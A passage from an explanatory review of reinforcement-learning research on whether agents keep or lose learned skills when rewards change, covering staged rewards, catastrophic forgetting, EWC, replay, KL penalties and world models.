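The robot also reuses its stored experience and, like Müller and Kudenko's learner, recalculates the old rewards. It stores the two parts of each reward separately so that it can combine them using the current w. A step with a base reward of 0.8 and an auxiliary reward of −0.4 counts as 0.8 in the first phase, 0.65 when w is 0.125 and 0.5 when w is 0.25. The old record stays valid because a new reward doesn't change what the action did to the cube. Reusing experience this way only works for off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that an earlier policy chose.

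### How much of the skill survived

Freitag and colleagues compared robots trained on staged rewards with robots trained on the full reward from the start. All tests were simulations, with three runs per setting. In four arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 collection, with a target weight of 0.25, staging raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, the success rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over target weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In twelve simpler control tasks, the average base reward rose from 0.419 to 0.594.

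The total reward in ManiSkill3 also rose, from 0.282 to 0.349, but nearly all of the net gain came from one task, pulling a cube with a tool. The directly trained arms earned about zero on that task, as a motionless arm would. On two of the other three tasks, they earned slightly more total reward than the arms trained in stages. Staging therefore helped most where the deductions had kept the robot from learning the task at all.

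These comparisons measure the benefit of staging, which isn't quite the same as persistence. At a weight of 0.25, the staged arms still had a success rate near 100% after the change, which shows that they kept their skill. Their success fell at higher weights, and at 0.75 both staged and directly trained arms ended near 0%. The first phase is the same for every target weight, so the staged arms had presumably learned these tasks and then lost the ability to do them.

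The task skill survives at moderate weights because the old reward remains part of the new one. Freitag and colleagues expected the change to be fairly stable because much of what raises the base reward also raises the total. But the old reward must also remain large enough. In the invented example, standing still earns more than doing the task when w is above 0.625. Something similar may have happened to the arms at 0.75.

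The wheeled robot provides a more direct test. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and in the main experiments this reward is not weighted, so it stays at 10. When it was instead included in the base reward, a target weight of 0.5 reduced it to 5 in the second phase. Robots trained with SAC then had trouble with the task, and a policy that pursued only the auxiliary terms scored better.

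### Sudden changes and resets

Freitag and colleagues raised the weight to 0.5 either at once or over 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 steps. Performance was similar in every case, with a slight tendency for slower changes to do better. The timing of the change also mattered little, provided that the first phase was long enough. Starting the second phase after 250,000 steps gave worse results than starting it after 500,000 or a million, but still better than direct training. In a swimming task, the two threshold rules never triggered the second phase, so the high base rewards under those rules come partly from robots that were never trained on the full reward.

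The researchers also tested what the robot needs to carry over from the first phase. When they reset the networks at the change, performance became unstable but soon recovered to a similar final level. When they deleted the stored experience, training became more variable, but the final result was again similar. These tests covered only two tasks with two runs each. The researchers also deleted the experience only once, at the start of a slow change, so the robot quickly refilled its store while w was still small.

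*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for an earlier version of the method, which introduced the full reward all at once. There, the network weights from the first phase were the main reason for the method's success. The gradual change of reward in the 2026 version may explain the difference. A reset network in the 2026 experiments first trained on almost the original task reward, with a store full of successful attempts to learn from, whereas in the earlier version it would have been subject to the full deductions immediately. The two versions also differ in their reward formulas and tasks, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a robot can keep a skill in its records as well as in its weights, and a test that resets only one of them will underestimate what the robot has retained.

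### A truck that slowed down

Adding reward terms in stages did little to improve a simulated truck's driving. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) trained the truck to drive 2.2 kilometres along a highway among 15 cars. The reward, in euros, subtracted 50 per hour for the driver, 0.50 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and 1,000 for a collision, a near collision or leaving the road. It added 2.78 in revenue for arriving.

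The first stage included the driver's time and the safety penalties. The second added the cost of electricity, and the third added the revenue. The table shows how often the truck arrived after each stage. The last column gives the results for training directly on the full reward.

| Measure | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | No stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals, costs in euros | 44.8% | 10.35% | 7.15% | 2.5% |
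| Average speed, costs in euros (m/s) | 11.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Arrivals, costs divided by distance | 57.45% | 49.15% | 73.5% | 73.25% |

The truck largely stopped driving once electricity cost money. This saved electricity but raised the average operating cost of an episode from 4.93 to 6.38 euros, because the driver had to be paid for longer.

The discount factor of 0.99 per one-second step helps to explain this apparently poor trade-off, because costs several minutes away hardly counted. If we ignore crashes, driving to the destination at 22 metres a second has a discounted cost of 0.88 euros in the first stage, while standing still until the episode ends after 500 steps costs 1.38 euros. In the second stage, electricity raises the cost of driving to 1.47 euros, so standing still is slightly cheaper. Without discounting, standing still would cost three times as much as driving in that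 stage.

The revenue in the third stage brings the net cost of driving down to 0.44 euros, so the truck should have gone back to driving. But a crash costs as much as the revenue from 360 trips, and the truck still crashed or left the road in almost 10% of episodes. It may have driven too badly for the revenue to be worth the risk. Staged training can't be the whole reason, since the truck trained without stages was even slower.

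Dividing the driver and electricity costs by the distance covered in each step made slow driving expensive. Arrivals then fell in the second stage and recovered in the third, but direct training worked just as well as staged training. In a separate experiment without stages, Pathare and colleagues multiplied the revenue by 36, and the truck arrived 98.8% of the time. The relative sizes of the rewards mattered far more here than their order, and the researchers found no particular advantage in staging.

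The order in which the reward terms were introduced may explain much of the difference between the truck and Freitag and colleagues' robots. The robots learned the task before deductions were added, whereas the truck was trained with deductions first and earned nothing for arriving until the last stage. Freitag and colleagues also describe a 2022 study of robotic assembly by Leyendecker and colleagues, who successfully raised the weights on constraints as the robot improved.

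### When a second box breaks the first skill

A skill can also fail when its reward hasn't changed. Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, trained a simulated arm to stack three boxes. The arm earned reward for placing one box in the first stage, two in the second and three in the third, and moved to the next stage when it succeeded 90% of the time.

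In their first attempt, the researchers set the inputs describing the later boxes to zero until the task included those boxes. The arm learned to place the red box. When the second stage switched on the inputs for the second box, the arm could no longer place the red one, although doing so still earned reward.

The network had never learned to use the inputs for the second box, which were zero until that box appeared. Each input is multiplied by weights, and a training step changes each weight in proportion to its input. While the input is zero, a weight that starts at a random value of 0.8 stays at 0.8 and contributes nothing. When the second box appears and the input becomes 0.5, that weight adds 0.4 to the network's internal sum. Many such additions can change the arm's movements completely. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the skill fails before any new training has overwritten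 it.

Showing the arm all the boxes from the start should have prevented this shift, but it didn't help.

| Training | Later boxes at first | Order of boxes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | Replaced by zeros | Fixed | 0% |
| Staged | Visible | Fixed | 0% |
| Staged | Visible | Random in each episode | 90% |
| No stages, boxes rewarded in turn | Visible | Fixed | 81% |

The arm practised its first skill only on the red box when the order was fixed, but on all three boxes when the order was random, so the weights for every box then received similar training. Anca and colleagues suspect that ordinary networks do poorly here because they process the same information differently when it comes through a different input. They didn't test a random order without stages, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from 81% to 90% came from staging.

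In another version, the researchers lengthened the episodes at each stage to allow time for the extra boxes. The arm placed the first box correctly, then used the second to push it aside. Completing the stack would have ended the episode and started a new one, which began with negative rewards. The researchers raised the bonus for finishing, but when they raised it too far, the arm threw the boxes towards their targets without building a tower. The longer episodes also changed how much reward the arm could expect from each position, so its value estimates took time to adjust. With two boxes, success reached 67% when episodes lengthened in stages and 90% when they were full length from the start.

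### Lifting a load and then lowering it

Two stages can also reward opposite movements. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (An, De Vincenti and colleagues, 2025) describes training pairs of four-legged robots, each with one arm, to pick up a box together, carry it and set it down. The lifting reward grows with the height of the box, and the lowering reward grows with its distance below the maximum height. If both applied with equal weight, the robots would gain nothing by raising or lowering the box.

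When the robots first reached the destination, they hardly ever tried to lower the box, because training had made lifting so likely. They therefore earned nothing more for arriving, and the learning method could increase the total reward by keeping them short of the destination, where they kept collecting rewards for carrying. Once the robots learned to put the box down, they began to forget how to lift it, and more episodes ended with the box gripped but still on the ground.

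An and colleagues dealt with both problems by changing the weight of each stage's rewards after every episode:

- if the episode ended in that stage, new weight = min(K × old weight, upper limit);
- otherwise, new weight = max(old weight ÷ K, lower limit).

K is a number above 1. Suppose for illustration that K is 1.1 and the weight on the lifting reward starts at its upper limit of 100. After ten episodes in which the robots get past lifting, the weight is down to about 39. If they then fail at lifting for ten episodes, it returns to 100. So the robots get extra reward for a skill when they start to lose it, and the weight falls again once they recover. When the robots kept stopping short of the destination, the same rule raised the carrying rewards until the robots went on to the next stage.

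The rule resolves the conflict by keeping the earlier rewards available during later training. Once a robot completes the whole task in five consecutive episodes, its weights stay fixed for the rest of training. The pairs eventually succeeded in 90.3% of simulated trials. In tests on real hardware, with learning switched off, a pair completed all of its first three runs. In three more runs, it delivered the box but stalled before setting it down because the system tracking its position lost the signal.

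The evidence about forgetting comes from one representative training run, with no matching run that lacked the rule. An and colleagues did compare alternatives on a simpler task, in which a robot had to reach four points in order. Giving the maximum reward for every completed stage left the robot stuck at the third point for about 3,000 training iterations, because the old rewards were so large that the small new one had little effect. Giving the minimum kept the robot from getting past the first point, because moving on meant giving up a good reward for one it couldn't yet earn.

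Continuing to reward a mastered stage made much less difference in *Mobile Robots through Task-Based Human Instructions using Incremental Curriculum Learning* (Muttaqien, Yorozu and Ohya, 2024). Simulated kitchen robots first learned to follow "Find the bread" and then "Find the bread, take it". Some still earned a reward for the part they had mastered, while others received a neutral reward for it. The continued reward only slightly sped up learning. The researchers suggest that the robots had already mastered each stage well enough before moving on. The task may also explain the result, because a robot can't take the bread without finding it, so the new reward already depended on the old skill. A reward for lowering a box doesn't depend on lifting in the same way, at least until the robot must complete the whole sequence.

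### Different orders, different hands

The order of rewards can affect the outcome even when the final reward is the same. Ojaghi, Mir and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Is More Influential Than Haptic Information During Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated three-fingered hand to lift a ball and rotate it. Training lasted 2,000 episodes, and the reward could change after the first 1,000. They tried five plans, with 60 runs of each, both with and without touch sensors:

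| First half | Second half |
|---|---|
| Lifting | Both |
| Rotating | Both |
| Both | Both |
| Both | Rotating |
| Both | Lifting |

The first three plans ended with the same reward but produced different combinations of lifting and rotating. Hands that began with one skill learned the other less efficiently when its reward was introduced. Some hands with touch sensors that began with rotation learned little lifting. Starting with the apparently simpler reward was therefore no advantage here, unlike in Freitag and colleagues' experiments. A heavy deduction for movement can prevent a hand from discovering how to lift, but rotation doesn't prevent it in the same way.

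In the last two plans, one reward stopped, and the unrewarded skill declined but did not disappear, even after another 1,000 episodes of training. The researchers report that all three plans that began with both rewards, including the one that stopped rewarding rotation halfway, ended with more rotation than the plan that began with rotation alone. In some runs, changing the reward also reversed part of a learned skill for about 250 episodes before the newly favoured skill improved.

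These differences don't isolate the effect of order. A hand rewarded for both skills throughout had twice as long to learn the second skill as one that began with lifting. Performance usually levelled off within 250 episodes of each half, so the extra practice may not explain much, but the hands also differed in ability when the reward changed. Training steps also got smaller during each half, which would have slowed any late forgetting. Ojaghi and colleagues still give good evidence that a skill can outlast its reward while learning continues.

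### Fading out detailed rewards

Helper rewards raise the opposite problem, because the trainer wants to remove them but keep the behaviour they taught. In robotics, they are often dense rewards, which give feedback at every step. A robot receives a sparse reward only when it completes the task or an important part of it.

In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), Luo, Dong and colleagues switched suddenly from dense to sparse rewards while a simulated arm learned to lift a block. The arm succeeded 99% of the time after the switch, compared with 65% for dense rewards alone and 60% for sparse rewards alone. The dense reward relied on a camera-based estimate of the block's position, which was typically off by about 1.4 centimetres. This reward could guide the arm towards the block early on, but the errors limited further improvement. Both rewards were highest for a lifted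 block, so the arm still had a reason to lift after the switch and was no longer misled by the position errors.

A gradual change in rewards had a much smaller effect in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *AtomicRL*. They trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on ten long tasks in simulation. The model received a dense reward based on a separate network's estimate of the robot's progress. The weight of this dense reward fell steadily during training, so that success on the whole task came to dominate the total reward.

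The model succeeded 89.6% of the time with the fading reward, 89.0% with a constant dense reward and 87.8% with the sparse reward alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that dense rewards help a weak policy to explore, but may later draw it towards small local gains instead of finishing the task. The results fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. With 50 trials per task, fading beat the constant dense reward by only three successes in 500 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had also learned from human demonstrations before this training began, so it depended less on the dense reward than Luo and colleagues' arm, which had to learn to lift the block by itself.

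## Game-playing agents that lose earlier skills in later training

Many game-playing agents, like Zhang and colleagues' robot model, learn from demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Later training can destroy these earlier skills, even when they would still earn reward. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain why this happens so easily in games.

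The situations in a game can be divided into close ones, which the agent meets at the start of every episode, and far ones, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. Suppose an agent already plays the far part well but the close part badly. Fine-tuning begins with the close part and changes weights that the agent uses for both. The damage to its far skill isn't corrected until it reaches the far part again, and by then it may have lost most of that skill.

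### A two-room example

In the simplest learning task that Wołczyk and colleagues studied, an agent walks right along a corridor to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. The agent's only input is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Two weights, w and b, set the log-odds of a step to the right, which are b − cw on the way out and b + cw on the way back.

Suppose pre-training covers only the second room, starts with both weights at zero, and ends when the agent steps left there 99% of the time. Fine-tuning then starts in the first room. If the apple is 30 squares away and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, the agent won't reach the apple regularly until it steps right about 65% of the time. The last column shows how much of the old skill is left at that point if the agent hasn't trained in the second room since pre-training.

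| c | Steps right in room 1, before fine-tuning | Steps left in room 2, before fine-tuning | Steps left in room 2, once room 1 reaches 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 99% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 40% |

When c is 1, fine-tuning changes b and w by amounts that cancel exactly in the second room. When c is 0.1, the two rooms look almost the same to the network and its behaviour depends mainly on b, so learning to step right in one room makes it step right in both. A longer corridor makes this worse. With the apple 60 squares away, the agent must step right about 80% of the time to reach it. For c = 0.1, only 24% of its steps in the second room would then still go left. In Wołczyk and colleagues' simulations, forgetting also increased with a smaller c and a longer corridor.

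The agent may also never recover. In another of the paper's examples, a single weight θ gives the probability of leaving the first room, and the probability of staying in the second is 2|θ − 0.5|. Each step into or within the second room earns a reward of 1, going back earns −1, and waiting in the first room earns 0. An agent trained only in the second room has θ = 0, so it always stays there but never leaves the first room. The best policy is θ = 1, which has a value of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. Fine-tuning from the first room raises θ because leaving is rewarded, but this also makes the agent less likely to stay in the second. The value reaches a local peak of 2.22 at θ = 0.11, and the agent stops learning there because any small change in θ would lower the value.

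### NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

NetHack is a dungeon game whose layout changes every game. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network that another team had trained on 115 billion recorded steps of play to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program. The network scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level. Wołczyk and colleagues then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, using the game's score as the reward.

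Plain fine-tuning reduced the score to 647, below the 776 of a network trained from scratch. When the researchers added a KL penalty for departing from the pre-trained policy, the score rose to 10,588, which was then a record for a neural network in this setting. They also had the agents continue 200 saved games from the point where AutoAscend had just reached the fourth level. The agent trained with the penalty consistently did better than the plain one, so the plain agent had lost skill on that level as well as the ability to reach it.

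This comparison probably overstates the effect of forgetting somewhat, because the researchers left the entropy bonus on in plain fine-tuning but switched it off when they used a countermeasure. The bonus pushes a policy towards random choice, as the two-action example showed, so it may have contributed to the fall to 647.

Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They first trained it from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while it practised the earlier rooms. The rate began to rise when the agent reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level. When the researchers used countermeasures against forgetting, the rate stayed close to its original level throughout.

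The strongest evidence for the mechanism comes from a simulated robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a row. When the arm already knew the last two tasks, it lost both skills during plain fine-tuning and did no better than if it had been trained from scratch. It did not forget the first two tasks when it already knew those, which it could practise from the start. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) had earlier reported a similar pattern, with fine-tuned agents getting better at the early steps of a long task and much worse at the later ones, although the later steps earned far more reward.

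The arm also kept little that would help it relearn. Wołczyk and colleagues scored its advantage over an untrained arm on a scale from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (perfect performance from the start). On the task of pushing an object around a wall, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 when one new task came before the known ones, and 0 when four did. During relearning, activity in the early layers of the arm's network moved back towards its old pattern, but the later layers reached a different solution. Krueger's networks, in contrast, recovered quickly when their original rules returned.

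### Elastic weight consolidation

One way to protect a skill is to hold in place the weights it depends on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training loss. After learning task A, a network that trains on task B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − aᵢ)².

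L_B is the loss on the new task alone, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and aᵢ is the value it had at the end of task A. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between θᵢ and aᵢ. Fᵢ sets how strongly changes to weight i are penalised, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the network's output probabilities. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) calculates it by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability over a sample of training data. Suppose two weights are both 0 after task A, and the new task's loss for each is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + F), so a weight with F = 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with F = 0.1 moves to 0.91.

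EWC works best when a good solution to the new task lies near the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect this in large networks, where many settings of the weights perform equally well. The penalty is also accurate only for small changes. In the two-action example, F for the log-odds is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 when the agent takes A 99% of the time. With λ = 1, the penalty for moving the agent to even odds is 0.10, although the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.64. EWC can therefore underestimate the damage when a policy that strongly favours one action changes a lot.

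Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in random order, returning to each game several times. Human-level play earned 1 point per game, and better play earned nothing extra. Agents trained without elastic weight consolidation (EWC) never reached a total of 1 out of 10. Agents with EWC learned several games but still scored lower than a separate network for each game. They also had a store of recent experience for each game and a few game-specific weights, which may have helped.

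In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to park in spaces at four different angles, one after another. They measured backward transfer, the average change in success on earlier tasks between the end of training on each and the end of all training. With PPO, a common on-policy method, backward transfer was −0.904, so the car lost nearly all its ability to do the earlier tasks. The best of five settings of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) improved this only to −0.764. Larger values of λ, the strength of EWC's penalty, also made the new task harder to learn.

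EWC stores two numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance. The original method stores a new pair for each task, but a later version keeps only the most recent weights and a running total of the importances, so its memory use stays constant as tasks are added.

### Replaying old experience

Replay keeps old experience in the training data, so the network continues to train on what it has already learned. Nolle and colleagues trained a car with SAC, which learns from stored experience, for 500,000 steps on each task, with a store that held the last million steps. The car kept its skill at the first task until about step 1.25 million, when that task's share of the store had fallen from a half to a quarter. It then began to forget as newer experience replaced the rest.

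When Nolle and colleagues instead chose one of the four tasks at random for each episode, all three learning methods did about as well as when trained on each task separately. The network could therefore hold all four skills, and training on them in sequence had caused the loss. The order of the tasks also affected learning. Cars that began with parallel parking, the hardest task, later did worse on the other three than cars trained on those tasks alone.

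Replay is harder to combine with on-policy learning, because an older policy chose the stored actions. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) describes CLEAR, a method that corrects for this by weighting each update by the current policy's probability of choosing the stored action, divided by the older policy's probability. CLEAR limits these weights so that no single example dominates. It also penalises the network when its action probabilities and value estimates on replayed experience move away from their earlier values.

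Replay takes up memory, and it can also worsen performance when the old experience no longer applies. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that weakened a simulated walking robot's motors. After a permanent change, the robot performed better when training favoured recent experience. When the original strength kept returning, the robot that retained more old experience recovered more strongly each time. A trainer deciding how much old experience to keep therefore has to guess whether the old conditions will return.

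An agent that can choose what to practise may not need a fixed schedule of replay. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated arm that regularly tested its own success at several skills. It practised a skill more often when its success rate was changing, whether up or down:

probability of practising skill i = ε/N + (1 − ε)·|LPᵢ|/Σ|LP|.

LPᵢ is the recent change in success on skill i, N is the number of skills, and ε is the share of practice that the arm spreads evenly across them. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the arm has three skills. If success has risen by 10 percentage points on the first, fallen by 30 on the second and held steady on the third, the arm spends 27% of its practice on the first, 67% on the second and 7% on the third. This rule resembles An and colleagues' rule for raising the reward for a skill that the robots were losing. Both rules require the agent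 to return to the old task often enough to detect the loss.

### Staying close to the old policy

EWC restricts the weights, but two networks with quite different weights can behave identically. A KL penalty restricts the behaviour itself. With π_old for the policy before fine-tuning and π for the current one, the trainer adds

β × average over situations s of KL(π_old(s) ‖ π(s))

to the loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The result depends heavily on which situations go into the average.

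One version, behavioural cloning, takes the situations from stored experience, so the agent rehearses its old choices in the far part of the game while it learns the close part. The other version, kickstarting, takes them from the agent's current play. The trainer then needs no old data, but the method doesn't directly protect old behaviour in rooms that the agent isn't visiting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for models that process images and text.

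Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot tasks. The pre-trained agents had never learned the early parts, so the penalty kept them behaving poorly there. Behavioural cloning worked in both, and the robot arm completed all four of its tasks 80% of the time. In NetHack, where the pre-trained network already played the first level fairly well, kickstarting did best.

| Method | NetHack score | What the trainer must keep | What it assumes |
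|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | Nothing | The agent will keep using its old skills |
| EWC | 3,976 | Old weights and their importance | A good solution lies near the old weights |
| Behavioural cloning | 7,610 | Old situations and the choices made there | The stored situations cover the skill |
| Kickstarting | 10,588 | A copy of the old policy | The old policy is worth imitating where the agent now plays |

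The table does not show which KL penalty is better, even for NetHack, because the researchers scheduled the two differently. The kickstarting penalty shrank by half about every 35,000 updates, which gave the agent increasing freedom to improve on the old policy, while the cloning penalty stayed constant. Cloning also better preserved the agent's skill at the box-pushing puzzles on the Sokoban levels, because its stored games included those levels from the start. The puzzles earn no immediate reward but unlock valuable equipment.

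Both KL penalties add computation because the trainer has to run extra examples or a second network. But behavioural cloning may need little data. The robot arm could still make progress with only 100 stored examples, although it lost more of its old skill at first.

Good retention on its own is easy to achieve. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that an agent can avoid forgetting if it stops learning, replays everything or uses a new network for every task. They also describe a "stability gap", in which performance on an old task drops sharply after a switch but later recovers. A single test soon after a switch could make such a drop look like permanent loss.

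### Forgetting in one part of an agent

The tests so far measure an agent's behaviour, which can decline even if the agent still represents the old task accurately. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, looked for this in an agent called DreamerV3. Its world model learns to predict what will happen next, how much reward the agent will get and whether the episode will end. Its policy network, called the actor, practises on short sequences that the world model generates.

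Nijjer trained the agent on four small grid-world tasks in sequence and kept all its experience for replay. In all three runs, the agent lost the second task, finding a way through gaps in walls. Its average return on that task ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6. The agent retained the first and third tasks.

Nijjer tested whether the world model had also forgotten the lost task by taking the average reward it predicted at steps where the agent had actually succeeded and subtracting the average it predicted at steps with no reward. A model that could no longer recognise success would score about zero. Nijjer then divided the score at the end of all training by the score just after the agent had learned the task. The ratios were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01, so the reward predictor had lost essentially nothing. It could still distinguish success from failure in episodes played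 by the deteriorated actor, too.

This result depends on replay. Without it, the agent's return on the first of two tasks fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27. Freezing the actor didn't help, because the world model kept learning and changed the internal representation that the actor used as input. A behaviour can therefore disappear even when the actor's weights stay the same.

Nijjer next froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill without any new experience of the real task. Ordinary reinforcement learning on generated sequences failed in all three runs. A second method restored the skill in all three runs, after between 2,000 and 7,500 updates. In this method, the actor generated several sequences, the world model scored them, and the actor learned to imitate the best quarter. Both methods used sequences from the same model, so the results differed because of how the actor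 learned from them. Nijjer suggests that reinforcement learning may have failed because it relied on overoptimistic value estimates, but did not test this.

The remedy, called dream rehearsal, applies the second method throughout training. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the actor makes 50 imitation updates for each earlier task. With dream rehearsal, all three runs passed all four tasks, using about 15% more computation. Three more runs passed a sequence of eight tasks.

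Most of the difficulty lay in scoring the sequences. Nijjer's first scoring rule kept counting predicted rewards after an episode had ended, so on one task between 10% and 38% of the imitated sequences walked into lava. A second rule corrected this but favoured sequences that wandered around with a high predicted value over those that reached the goal. The final rule is

score = 10·[G > 0.3] + G + γ^H·p_H·V.

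G is the discounted reward within the sequence, counted only up to the predicted end of the episode. The bracket equals 1 if G exceeds 0.3, and 0 otherwise. The last term is the estimated value V of the final state, discounted over the H steps and multiplied by p_H, the probability that the episode is still going. Suppose one sequence reaches the goal, earns 0.9 and ends, while another earns nothing but finishes in a state with a discounted value of 0.95. The first scores 10.9 and the second 0.95.

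Imitating successful stored episodes also passed all four tasks in all three runs, but it retained less of the vulnerable task, with an average return of 0.684 compared with 0.815 for dream rehearsal. Nijjer gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.24 for the difference, but with three runs this is the range from the smallest difference to the largest. The evidence that the reward predictor retained what it had learned is stronger than the evidence that generated sequences are better than real ones, and both come from small grid worlds.

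Nolle and colleagues' parking experiment is consistent with Nijjer's result. Their third learning method also used a world model, and it forgot earlier skills about as quickly as PPO did. They suggest that the policy remained specific to each task even if the world model did not, but they did not test the two parts separately.

### How different the new task is

Training on a new task might damage an earlier skill more if the new task is very different from the old one, or if it is confusingly similar. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted online in August 2026, Graham (2023) tried to measure this directly. An agent learned to cross a network of points from the far left to the far right in as few steps as possible. Graham then changed some of the connections, trained the agent on the altered network, and tested it again on the original.

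Graham measured forgetting as the absolute difference in path length on the original network before and after the second round of training. To measure how much the networks differed, Graham averaged two geometric distances, one comparing the areas of the regions that the connections enclosed and the other comparing the positions of the points. The direct measure, the smallest number of edits that turns one network into the other, would have taken too long to compute.

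In 100 trials at each of three network sizes, Graham found that task difference alone had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. Forgetting varied widely, sometimes by thousands of steps. At the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was highest for the most similar and the most different networks, but few networks fell at those extremes.

Graham's measure of forgetting may have hidden a real effect, because it used an absolute difference, which counts an improvement as forgetting. The test also let the agent choose partly at random, so it could take long detours without having forgotten anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a perfectly trained agent ten steps from the goal would be only about twice as likely to take the best step as to turn back. The agent also stored a separate value for each connection, so training on one could not damage another through shared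 weights, as it can in a neural network.

The pattern is clearer in supervised networks, where Ramasesh and colleagues found the most forgetting when tasks were moderately similar. A plausible explanation is that moderately similar tasks share weights but need different answers, whereas training on a nearly identical task also practises the old skill, and a very different task relies on other weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' measurements partly support this. In a network trained with EWC to recognise scrambled digits, tasks that differed more had less overlap in the weights they depended on, especially in the early layers.

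Reinforcement learning experiments have not consistently shown this pattern. Wołczyk and colleagues added a constant to the robot arm's inputs in the first two of four stages and left the inputs unchanged in the last two, which the arm already knew. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 and 10 caused complete forgetting. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that the effect depends on the game. Training on one part of Pong usually improved an agent's predictions in other parts, while training on any part of Montezuma's Revenge made its predictions worse in all the others.

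### Changed tasks and changed rewards

In most of these experiments, the old behaviour would still have earned reward if the agent had returned to the old situation. Losing it was a side effect of learning something else. When the reward for the same situation changes, however, the trainer may want the agent to give up the old behaviour.

| Experiment | What changed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues, NetHack | The parts of the game the agent visited | Same game score throughout fine-tuning |
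| Wołczyk and colleagues, Montezuma's Revenge and robot arm | New stages came before the known ones | Same for the known stages |
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues, Atari | The whole game | Each game's own score |
| Nolle and colleagues, parking | Angle of the parking space | Same formula |
| Nijjer, grid worlds | The whole task | Success in the current task |
| Graham, networks of points | Connections between points | Same goal and reward |

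Even an unchanged reward formula can encourage something unhelpful in a new task. Nolle and colleagues' reward depended partly on the difference between the car's direction and a target direction. This worked for the first three angles, but in parallel parking it penalised a car parked correctly but facing the other way.

Countermeasures against forgetting can get in the way when the reward itself changes. Return to the agent that takes A 99% of the time, and suppose that B now earns 1 and A earns nothing. With a KL penalty of strength β towards the old policy, the reward and the penalty balance when

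β(0.99 − p) = p(1 − p),

where p is the new probability of A. With β = 1, the agent goes on choosing A 90% of the time however long it trains. With β = 0.1, it still does so about 10% of the time. The trainer would have to weaken or remove the penalty to let the agent adapt fully.

Replaying old experience during later training can fail when the goal changes. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) moved the goal in tasks where the agent's observations stayed the same. Suppose going left earned a reward of 1 and going down earned 0 before the change, and the reverse afterwards. A network that learns from equal amounts of old and new experience will value both moves at 0.5 and have no basis for choosing between them. Kessler and colleagues call this interference and distinguish it from forgetting, because no single policy can do both tasks well unless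 it knows which goal applies.

Kessler and colleagues give each task its own output layer on top of shared layers, much as Krueger gave each part of a task its own memory block. The agent clears its stored experience when a new task begins, and EWC protects the shared layers. At test time, nobody tells the agent which task it faces, so it tries the output layers and favours those that earn more reward. In the experiments, this came close to the best possible performance where ordinary replay failed. The old behaviour remains available after the reward changes, but the agent uses it only when it earns more reward.

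## Agents that keep an old behaviour when the reward moves

Many of the game-playing agents lost skills that would still have earned reward. Agents can also have the opposite problem and keep a behaviour when something else now earns more. Researchers have observed this in a video game called CoinRun and in a set of small grid worlds. They didn't use staged rewards to teach the behaviour in either case, so these experiments provide evidence about persistence in general but little about staging.

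### A coin in a new place

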